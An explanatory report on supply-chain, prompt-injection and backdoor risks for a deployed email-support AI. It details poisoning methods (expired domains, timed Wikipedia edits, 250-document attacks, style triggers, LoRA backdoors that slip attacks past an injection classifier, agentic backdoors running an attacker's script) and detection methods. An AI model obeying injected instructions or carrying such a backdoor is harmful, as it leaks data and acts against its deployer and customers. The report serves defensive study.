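# Backdoors, vulnerable open-source components and adversarial attacks as operational risks for deployed AI systems

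## What is a deployed AI system made of, and where can an attacker get in?

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software, data and connections that let an organisation use it for real work. Smith and Ingram (2025) point out in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that the model is one component in a larger system of data stores and other programs. Outsiders supply most of those parts. An attacker can work through what the model learned, the software around it, or the messages that reach it once it is running. The deployer is the organisation that runs the system for its staff or customers, whether or not it trained the model, and it bears the consequences in each case.

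Suppose an online retailer uses an AI assistant to answer customer email. One of its engineers downloaded an open-weight model from a public hub and trained it further on several years of support tickets. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters others can download and run. The company runs the model on its own machines using an inference server, the program that loads the model and passes requests to it. An AI gateway connects the assistant to models from outside providers and holds the keys to the company's accounts with them. The assistant also has tools to read the support mailbox, look up orders and send replies, which make it an agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text.

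### Where the model comes from

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. A training program sets the weights automatically. It gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and habits of phrasing from the text, along with anything else that someone, including an attacker, put there.

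Pre-training, the largest round of training, draws on text from the open internet. Efficiently training a model with 520 billion parameters may take 11 trillion tokens, according to an estimate cited by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). No developer can read that much text, and usually no single organisation controls all of it. Some datasets are only lists of links to other people's servers, so an attacker can buy one of the listed domains and change what it serves. Placing chosen examples in training data to change what the model learns is called data poisoning.

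Several other parties may have handled the weights before the company downloads them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading public hub, and found large family trees in which developers had adapted one model from another. The hub held over 2.5 million public models by February 2026, according to Melina Beykou's guest commentary for RUSI, *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*. Most of those models matter little, so downloads are a better measure of exposure. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads were of models that had been adapted at least twice.

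The company can find out little about this history. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face; 2,008 stated which models they used, and only 308 directly mentioned their datasets. The researchers had to rely on what uploaders had chosen to write about a model's ancestry. The engineer can't learn it by opening the file either. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights in the way they can often audit open-source code.

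A checksum is a short fingerprint computed from a file. According to guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and seven partner agencies abroad, it confirms only that the file matches its source. It cannot reveal changes made before publication, such as a backdoor.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The company has a much better view of this data because it owns the tickets and can read them. But customers wrote a good part of every ticket, so anyone who has sent in a complaint may have contributed a training example. Whoever archived the complaint probably didn't check it for poisoned data.

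### The software that runs it

Weights do nothing until a program loads them and runs them on new input, which is called inference. Like most software, the inference server has dependencies, the packages it needs to run, and those packages need others. An engineer can install them all with one command, which downloads them from a package registry such as PyPI, the public registry for Python. In the applications that Ma and colleagues studied, developers had named 6,089 library versions, and these brought in another 2,773 that the developers had not named.

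Dependencies are at least easy to list. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the code of 52 open-source language models and found 388 third-party packages. Among the repositories with a dependency file, 75.8% included at least one package version with a known vulnerability, an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit. The paper's count of 30 such repositories does not yield exactly that percentage, so "about three quarters" is safer. The repositories were for model development, with an average creation year of 2021, and listing a vulnerable version does not prove that an attacker could reach the flaw. Still, half of the flaws in the packages were publicly disclosed more than 56 months after they were introduced, so even an up-to-date list of known vulnerabilities is never complete.

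New versions reach the registry through a release pipeline, the automated steps that test, build and publish a program. The pipeline needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give a person or program access to a service. An attacker who obtains them can publish under a trusted name to everyone who installs the package. Smith and Ingram describe misconfigurations in the pipeline of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework, that would have let an attacker create malicious releases.

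An attacker does not always need credentials to get in. In late 2022 somebody uploaded a package to PyPI under the name "torchtriton", which was also the name of a legitimate dependency that the machine-learning framework PyTorch kept in its own index for test builds. When users installed those builds, the installer gave priority to the copy on PyPI. The false package collected usernames, environment variables (settings where programs often keep credentials) and files from home directories, and sent them out. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a component or supplier they trust.

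The gateway also deserves particular care. Though small, it holds the keys for every provider the company uses, so a poisoned release is unusually valuable to an attacker. The 2026 compromises of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, illustrated this.

### When an email arrives

Suppose a customer writes to ask where her parcel is. The assistant's software combines the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) and her message into one text and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request to look up her order. The software looks it up, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this process until the model outputs a finished reply, which the software sends to the customer.

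The model receives the company's rules, the customer's words and the database record as a single sequence of tokens, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. An attacker can therefore put instructions in an email, and the model may follow them. This attack is known as indirect prompt injection.

The company's view of its own system varies a good deal along the way:

| Stage | Who supplies the part | Who else can alter it | What the company can inspect |
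|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The original developer, using web text | People who control pages in the dataset | Usually no more than a summary of sources |
| Public hub | The uploader, who may not be the original developer | Anyone who adapted the model earlier, or who takes over the uploader's account | The files and their checksums, but not what the weights encode |
| Fine-tuning | The company | Customers who wrote tickets; staff with access | All the examples, given time |
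| Inference server and dependencies | Mostly open-source maintainers | Anyone who obtains a maintainer's credentials or enters a release pipeline | Source code, version lists, published vulnerabilities |
| AI gateway | An open-source project or a vendor | The same intruders; outside providers can also change the models behind it | Its own settings and logs, but not the providers' models |
| Live use | Customers and the order database | Anyone who knows the support address | Every message, reply and tool call, if it keeps logs |

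### Three threats, and how they meet

The main threats differ in when and where the attacker acts. An attacker plants a model backdoor before deployment, through the training data, the training process or the weights. The backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a word, a style of writing or a patch in an image. For example, whoever uploaded the company's model might have trained it to disclose another customer's order whenever an email contains a certain odd phrase. The assistant would otherwise work normally, so tests without the phrase would not reveal the backdoor.

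A hostile or flawed software component does its damage at build time, when an engineer installs it, or at run time, when the server executes it, even if the model itself is sound. An adversarial input arrives while the system is in use, and the attacker needs no access to the company's machines or suppliers. The input may be an adversarial example, which is altered (often slightly) so that the model gives a wrong answer, or an email containing instructions for the model.

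These differences determine which defences can work. As *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) observes, a conventional software supply-chain attack injects executable malware, whereas a backdoor from an untrusted dataset or training provider modifies the behaviour of the model itself, which conventional security mechanisms often have difficulty detecting. A malware scanner looks for malicious code, which a model backdoor may not contain. Conversely, the company could test the assistant's answers for a month and never notice a package that copies its credentials.

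However, the way an attack arrives can mislead people about what kind of attack it is. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a model repository can include code that runs as soon as a program loads the model. An attacker who plants such code is attacking through a software component, even though the code comes in the same folder as the weights.

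One incident can involve more than one of these threats. A backdoor needs an input to trigger it, so Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as requiring control of both the training data and the data the model later receives. They also describe how an attacker who can change the training code, including third-party libraries, can use it to plant a backdoor. An input can also exploit a software flaw. LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to other programs, had a flaw in its mathematics component that let text from the model run as Python code. Anyone who could steer the model's output with a well-chosen message could therefore run commands on the machine. Fixing the component would have blocked this attack, as would preventing the message from steering the model, though less reliably.

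### What counts as failure

For the deployer, an attack matters through the operational failure it causes. That failure can take four forms.

- **Leaked data.** The assistant sends one customer's address to another, or a poisoned package copies the gateway's keys. The model can leak too, since language models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data, and support tickets are full of them.
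- **Wrong output.** The assistant misstates the returns policy or directs a customer to a fraudulent site.
- **Unauthorised action.** It sends mail that nobody asked for, or looks up orders unrelated to the message in hand.
- **Outage.** The assistant stops, or becomes too slow to be of use.

When an AI system slows down, an attacker may well have caused it. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers who once mainly sought higher privileges and movement through a network now also try to slow AI systems down, flood them with false positives or lower their accuracy. An attacker can also slow a system through the model's input, by injecting a prompt that tells the model to do a long task before answering.

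NIST's categories differ slightly from these. Its taxonomy lists privacy compromise, integrity violation and availability breakdown, and for generative AI it adds misuse enablement (getting round the restrictions an owner has placed on a system). Wrong output and unauthorised action both fall under integrity violation. The two are worth separating for a company, because staff can correct a bad draft before it goes out but can't recall an email the assistant has already sent.

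### Describing the attacker

Nobody can say whether the assistant is secure without specifying the attacker. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, the stage at which they act, what they can control and what they know. The NIST taxonomy provides a common vocabulary for all four.

Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities that an attacker on generative AI may have: training data control, model control, query access (the ability to submit requests to the model) and resource control (the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will take in). The customer who wrote a poisoned ticket two years ago had training data control. The uploader on the hub had model control, despite never having dealt with the company. A stranger who sends an email today has something close to query access if the sender is regarded as the assistant's user, or to resource control if the support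 team is.

The attacker who steals a package maintainer's credentials fits less neatly into NIST's taxonomy, which lists "source code control" for predictive systems, such as image classifiers, but not for generative ones. The taxonomy also deliberately leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity, so a deployer who used it as a complete checklist would miss much of what can go wrong with the inference server and the gateway.

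Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and the model's architecture. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing and can only use the system as others do. Grey-box attacks lie between. Because the company chose an open-weight model, an attacker who guesses which one can download the same weights and test attacks in private. They still don't know how the company fine-tuned it, so the attack is grey-box. A closed model from an outside provider would make this testing harder but not impossible, since some adversarial inputs that attackers develop on open-weight models also work on closed ones.

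Researchers study white-box attacks largely to test defences against the worst case, so the company cannot infer how likely an attack is from a high attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result) in such a study. Smith and Ingram argue that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than attacks that require calculations on the model's internals, provided the attacker already has access to the system. That condition matters a great deal for the email assistant, because an attacker needs access to steal the gateway's keys, whereas anyone can write to the support address.

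## How is a backdoor put into a model, and how much access does it take?

An attacker plants a backdoor with the same procedure that teaches a model everything else: training that reduces the model's error on its examples, measured by a number called the loss. The attacker mixes in examples that contain the trigger and carry the answer the attacker wants, and training then lowers the loss on both kinds at once. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, give the objective in a form that comes down to minimising this sum:

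(1 − α) × [average of L(f(x, θ), y) over clean examples] + α × [average of L(f(x̂, θ), yᵗ) over poisoned examples]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f for its output and L for the loss. A clean input x has the right answer y, while x̂ is an input containing the trigger and yᵗ is the attacker's target. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the poisoned examples count. A supplier who trains the model can choose α freely. For an attacker who can only slip examples into another organisation's data, α is fixed at the poisoned share of the data, because the developer minimises the average loss over the whole mixture.

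An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor because it measures only the first term, which the attacker has also kept low. Keeping one term low does not make it much harder to keep the other low, because the trigger distinguishes the inputs to which the second term applies.

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the first demonstration of a backdoor in *BadNets*, using image classifiers. They imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it if its accuracy on a private test set reaches an agreed level. Their first model read handwritten digits, and one of the triggers was a single bright pixel in the corner. They added copies of training images with the pixel and a false label to the training set, then retrained the model. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.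 On images with the pixel, the model gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91% of the time.

They then backdoored models that classify American traffic signs, using a trigger about the size of a sticky note at the bottom of the sign. Depending on the sticker's design, the models classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was 90.0% for the model without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. In the worst case, however, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful customer might have caught.

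The backdoor also partly survived when a second user adapted the model to Swedish signs by retraining its final layers on clean images. The adapted model classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of marked ones. Gu and colleagues had noticed that certain neurons responded only to the trigger, so they strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the weights leading into those neurons in the original model by 20. This required only editing numbers in the model file, with no new training data. After the same Swedish retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on marked signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

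In BadNets, the attacker ran the whole training process, and Gu and colleagues pointed out that the digit attack worked with poisoned images making up "only" 10% of the data. Later attackers have needed far less poisoned data and much less access.

### Three routes in

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the attacker controls | Can the attacker test the backdoor first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | Pages that a dataset will collect | A tiny part of the pre-training text, and none of the later training | Only on a model of their own |
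| Fine-tuning data | A way to contribute examples, for instance as a contractor | Some of the examples | Only on a similar model |
| Published weights or adapters | An account on a model hub and something people want to download | The data, the training and the finished weights | Yes, on the very file the victim will download |

An attacker who plants text on the web has the least control but could, in principle, reach the most victims, because many models could be trained on the same poisoned corpus. The first difficulty is getting the text into that corpus.

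### Getting into a web dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could alter a training set. Researchers had long assumed that attackers could do this and studied only the consequences.

One method takes over expired domains in datasets that are only lists of links. In an image dataset of this kind, each user downloads the pictures afresh, so whoever buys a lapsed domain can serve a different picture under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million images. To see who would have been affected, they bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, serving no images at all. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also trained a model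 on a local copy of the dataset in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. In 60% of attempts this made the model misclassify one picture they had chosen in advance. (That is targeted poisoning without a trigger, but a backdoor could enter by the same door.)

The other method is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into one of the periodic snapshots that AI developers train on. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. The copying program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about half an hour. That is accurate enough to give an attacker a fair chance of getting text into the snapshot. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5%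 of English Wikipedia articles this way, although they conceded that rate limits and bans would probably keep the real figure well below that.

Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic checksums, called hashes, and the most popular download tool can use them to reject any picture that has changed. But three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release came without hashes. Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file exactly, so a strict check would have discarded most of the surviving data. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order or holding back each snapshot until trusted editors had had time to correct it.

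A hash can't detect poisoned content that was already on the page when the hash was computed. Carlini and colleagues had no good defense for general web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare against. An attacker can publish poisoned pages and wait for a crawler to collect them.

### The 250-document experiment

According to the formula above, the share of poisoned data should matter, and researchers used to describe attacks by that share, typically 0.1% of the corpus. For a large model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the absolute number of poisoned documents.

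The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each one. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

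Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned to associate the trigger with random text would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. To test for this, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to guess as a draw from 50 equally likely options. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

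The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every model size, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was no better protected than the smallest model, although it had seen more than 20 times as much clean text.

Souly and colleagues put the 250 documents at 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, which is about 420,000 tokens, or 1,680 per document. The recipe for the documents suggests about half that length, but the models' tokenizer may have split the random strings into more tokens than the tokenizer used to generate them. For the 600-million-parameter model, trained on its standard 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data. That share is about 22 times as large, but the attack worked no better.

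In a second set of experiments, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to teach it a different behaviour: switching from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on largely determined how often the attack worked.

To explain why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, and that larger models need fewer examples to learn from. Another, simpler reason may be that a rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so clean examples give the model little evidence against what the poisoned ones teach. Still, the backdoor gradually weakened when the researchers continued training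 Pythia on clean data alone.

### How far the result carries

The behaviour tested was simple. In its own account of the study, Anthropic called it low-stakes and said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for more harmful behaviour, such as writing flawed code or getting round safety rules. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly objects that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A model of 520 billion parameters would be 40 times larger than the largest one tested. If its developer used the 11 trillion tokens estimated for that size, 250 documents would be about 0.000004% of the data. The trend may well continue to that size, but the experiment did not test models that large.

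In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues studied harmful behaviour. They trained three models, of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. This training began with supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. When it encountered the trigger, the finished agent was supposed to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without touching the model again.

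The form of the poisoned documents and the choice of trigger both made a large difference. Many of the documents contained no sample conversations and instead stated the rule linking the trigger to the command in ordinary-looking technical prose, such as notes on a software change. In most configurations, these worked much better than imitation transcripts. The better trigger was a file path containing the name of an AI company, which could appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help.

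With both choices, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the malicious command in response to 92.7% of triggered requests, and the smaller models did so for 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker had to plant in text the agent would read, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. The agents issued the command on at most 0.06% of test prompts without the trigger, and they scored as well as unpoisoned models on tests of general ability.

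Hu and colleagues arrived at the 92.7% by giving the agent 32 attempts at each request and counting a success if any attempt contained the command. If every request carried the same risk, the success rate per attempt would be about 8%. They argue that the measure suits a deployed agent, which may meet the trigger many times, and one success is enough when the command gives an attacker control of the machine. However, the figure is not comparable with single-attempt rates from other papers.

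The experiment also used much more poisoned text than the earlier study. At 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, it came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times the text in the 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues lowered the share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the amount was close to that in the earlier study, and the largest model still ran the command some of the time. This result is suggestive, but it rests on single training runs. Because all three models had the same amount of training text, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share. It does show that a dangerous behaviour can survive a full round of clean training, at least in small models.

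Other evidence on survival is mixed:

- Souly and colleagues ran a simulated alignment test on their language-switching backdoor, training the models to answer German questions in English. On Pythia, this cut the success rate almost to zero. On GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought it below 30%.
- Earlier experiments, which *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises, poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data with four aims. Backdoors for producing gibberish, shifting the model's stated beliefs and revealing its prompt survived fine-tuning and DPO, while one for getting round safety rules did so less well.
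- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests stopped working after clean DPO on safety data.
- In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor with a similar purpose still worked on more than 60% of unsafe prompts after safety training, provided the attacker had added it a little at a time. Safety training erased the same backdoor when the attacker added it all at once.

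Most of these results roughly fit one pattern, in which later training seems to remove a backdoor only if it practises the behaviour that the backdoor corrupts. Safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests but very little about what to do when a certain file path appears, which may be why DPO left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost intact. The gradual attack on decentralised training fits the pattern less well, which suggests that how a backdoor is inserted also matters.

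An attacker must also get the documents into the corpus. Souly and colleagues placed their 250 documents in the data themselves, and Hu and colleagues also assumed that theirs would be included. Anthropic argues that real attackers have mostly been limited by this step, since one who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could always make the page longer. Developers also filter what they crawl. Documents that end in hundreds of random tokens look easy for a filter to remove as low-quality text, whereas technical prose with one false statement in it does not. But at the length of the earlier documents, 100 million tokens of such prose would fill about 60,000 pages. The 250-document figure is best read as evidence that a huge corpus does not dilute poison as people had supposed, but it is a poor estimate of the work a serious attack would take.

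### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than web corpora, and an attacker needs fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. In their similar tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, run through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% on the language-switching task, whatever the size of the dataset. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave a success rate above 90%.

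The position of poisoned examples in the training data also matters. When Souly and colleagues put them all at the start of fine-tuning, the clean data that followed mostly undid their effect. An outside contributor can rarely choose the order, but training data is commonly shuffled at random, which helps the attacker.

In these experiments, the attacker wrote both the request and the answer. One determined customer could perhaps send the retailer in the running example a hundred poisoned tickets, but would write only the requests. The company's own staff write the replies that the model learns to imitate, so the customer would have to provoke the desired reply from them each time. A contractor whom the company pays to write or tidy up sample conversations controls both the request and the reply. Souly and colleagues mention contractors as a possible way in, but note that researchers have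 studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning the web.

### Adapters and finished weights

Someone who publishes a model does not need such patience. Much of what people publish consists of adapters, small files that modify a larger model. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to them. For each weight matrix W that it modifies, the adapter stores two narrow matrices, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. The width of B and A is called the rank. Because B and A contain far fewer numbers than W, the adapter is quick to train and download.

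*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested whether such a small file can hold a backdoor. Lelle trained an adapter that turned a model of 1.5 billion parameters into a classifier that flags attempted prompt injections. He added a few attacks that began with the trigger and were labelled "benign" to the 546 training examples. Ten of these had almost no effect. With 15, the trigger got about 31% of test attacks past the classifier, with 20 about 73%, and with 25 all of them in his first run. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was 95.7% both with no poisoned examples and with 25. The test set had only 116 prompts, but the rise in successful attacks is too steep to be an accident. A larger model needed fewer poisoned examples, and five were enough to get 58% of attacks through.

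The risk is greater because a company might well download such a classifier to protect its email assistant, and anyone who knew the trigger could then evade it. The company could verify the base model against its published hash, but that check would not cover the adapter. Lelle also found that the backdoor did not require the exact phrase he had trained. That phrase cited one internet standard by number, but citations of other standards in the same series also activated the backdoor.

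A model's publisher can tune an attack in ways that someone who poisons web data cannot, because the publisher sets the loss function, tests the result and can start again if it doesn't work well enough. BadNets showed that a publisher can also edit the weights directly. Some files distributed with the weights can carry a backdoor too.

### An email in the wrong style

Most of the triggers described so far are odd strings or stickers, which someone looking at the input might notice. Wei and colleagues used writing style instead. They had a language model rewrite ordinary sentences in one of six styles, including biblical, legal and informal, while keeping the meaning. They then trained models to respond to the style, so no particular word reveals the trigger.

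The paper describes a business setting similar to the retailer's. An attacker publishes a capable model on a public platform, with the backdoor in an adapter or in a system prompt hidden in the model's configuration. A company builds its email assistant on the model. Later, the attacker sends the support address a plausible enquiry in which a few sentences are worded slightly like scripture. The assistant drafts a correct and helpful reply, but the scriptural wording triggers the backdoor, and the assistant adds a line inviting the reader to visit a particular website for more information. An employee in a hurry may send it. If the company saves good replies as templates, the link will later go out to customers who have never had contact with the attacker. The attacker doesn't need access to the company's machines or advance knowledge of which company will use the model.

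Here the attacker's target yᵗ is the normal answer with an extra sentence at the end. In a long reply, the extra sentence is a small part of the text and contributes little to the loss, so the model may learn it unreliably. Wei and colleagues therefore added a term to the objective that rewards the sentence in triggered replies and penalises it everywhere else. This raised success rates by around 30% on average across the styles. With the biblical style, the fine-tuned models inserted the sentence in at least 97.0% of triggered cases, even in tasks the attacker had not prepared for. They also inserted it in up to 2.5% of replies to ordinary messages.

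That last figure could be the attack's weak point, because a support desk that handles 1,000 emails a day might see as many as 25 drafts a day with an unexplained link, and someone would probably ask where it came from. The number of accidental triggers depends on the style the attacker chooses. Many real customers write informally and some write like lawyers, so a backdoor tied to either style would often go off by accident. Few customers write in a biblical style, which makes it a more dependable trigger but also a more noticeable one.

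## Can a backdoor be found or removed before the model is used?

A backdoor can sometimes be found or removed before the model is used. Researchers have found most of the simple backdoors they planted in language models of up to 14 billion parameters, using a scanner that wasn't given the triggers. But no existing test can show that a downloaded model is free of backdoors, and removal is even less reliable than detection.

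The number of possible triggers makes the search hard. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different sequences of five tokens, and many language models have larger vocabularies. Trying all of those sequences at a million a second would take about a billion years. A searcher might also overlook the right one, because they don't know what the backdoor does and a reply with one extra link looks much like any other. Some triggers are writing styles, such as the biblical wording in the email attack, rather than fixed sequences.

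Finding a phrase that makes a model misbehave does not prove that someone sabotaged it. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began work in 2020 on TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors, which it calls Trojans. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes "natural" Trojans that models develop by themselves from misleading patterns in their training data, such as pictures of cows that always include grass. These natural Trojans make it hard to tell an attacked model from a flawed one. A deployer will still want to know about them, because an attacker can exploit them too.

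### Checking the training data

Two methods from 2018 look for poisoned examples in the data itself. Both rely on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes an input. In the BadNets attack on traffic signs, the training images labelled "speed limit" included real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a sticker. The model learned to give both the same label, but it recognised them by different features, so their activations tend to differ. The method known as spectral signatures exploits that difference:

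1. Run all the training examples with one label through the trained model and record the activations in a late layer.
2. Subtract the average, then find the direction in which the remaining values vary most.
3. Score each example by how far it lies along that direction, discard the highest scorers and retrain the model.

Activation clustering uses the same recordings but sorts them into two groups by similarity. If one group is much smaller than the other, someone inspects the smaller group for poisoned examples.

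Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that such methods assume the defender has the poisoned training set. The online retailer in the running example has only its own support tickets, which it could check, although the free-text replies have no labels to sort them by. Deployers rarely have the data used to train a downloaded model, so TrojAI concentrated on finished models.

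### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for backdoors in a trained image classifier. For each possible label, it computes the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to images of other things. In a clean model, the patch usually has to cover a good part of the image. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so its target label needs a much smaller patch, which often resembles the trigger.

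Trying every label is slow, so K-Arm, a tool from the TrojAI programme, concentrates on labels whose patches are already small or shrinking fast. This cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with older tools. Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, although it needs a lot of computing power.

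Language models are much harder to search this way because they have no short list of labels to try, and a program can't adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public competition in which methods of this type had a recall of about 16% on Pythia models, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random.

Triggers defined by their meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, add another difficulty. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers in models whose harmful behaviour they already knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, and a deployer would not know the harmful behaviour in advance.

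### Reading activations

A linear probe is a simple test that detects a backdoor while the model is processing an input. TrojAI researchers collected activations for texts in which the trigger had worked and for texts in which no backdoor was active, then subtracted one average from the other:

d = [average activation, backdoor active] − [average activation, backdoor inactive]

To test a new input, the researchers took the dot product of its activation and d. A high score means the input resembles the triggered ones. They trained probes at every layer of 40 language models and measured the AUC, the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. At the best layer, the median AUC was 0.993. The AUC averaged 0.998 for backdoors whose response came immediately after the trigger in training, but only 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. The researchers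 needed to know the trigger to train the probe, so the method is of little use for finding an unknown backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid that requirement by comparing the suspect model with another model they assume to be clean. They fine-tune this reference model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's. Because these prompts almost never activate the backdoor, the reference model does not learn to imitate it. The researchers then run both models on a wider range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ. The highest-ranked prompts should be close to the trigger in meaning, even if their wording differs.

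One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Trigger prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above the average for benign prompts, while prompts that nearly matched the trigger scored fewer than 4 above it. For a backdoor that needed two conditions at once, trigger prompts scored only about 7 standard deviations above average. The method produces a ranking, and a person must judge whether it reveals a backdoor. Its success also depends on the test prompts including something close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately added a few groups of such prompts, which they argue any large collection would contain.

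| Method | What it needs | Can the retailer use it on the downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | The training data and a model trained on it | No, only on data it has itself |
| Neural Cleanse and its successors | The weights, clean inputs and a list of possible labels | Only if the model is a classifier |
| Linear probe | Activations and examples of triggered inputs | Only once it suspects a particular trigger |
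| Activation matching | The weights, a clean reference model and ordinary prompts | Yes, if it can afford a short training run |

### Microsoft's scanner

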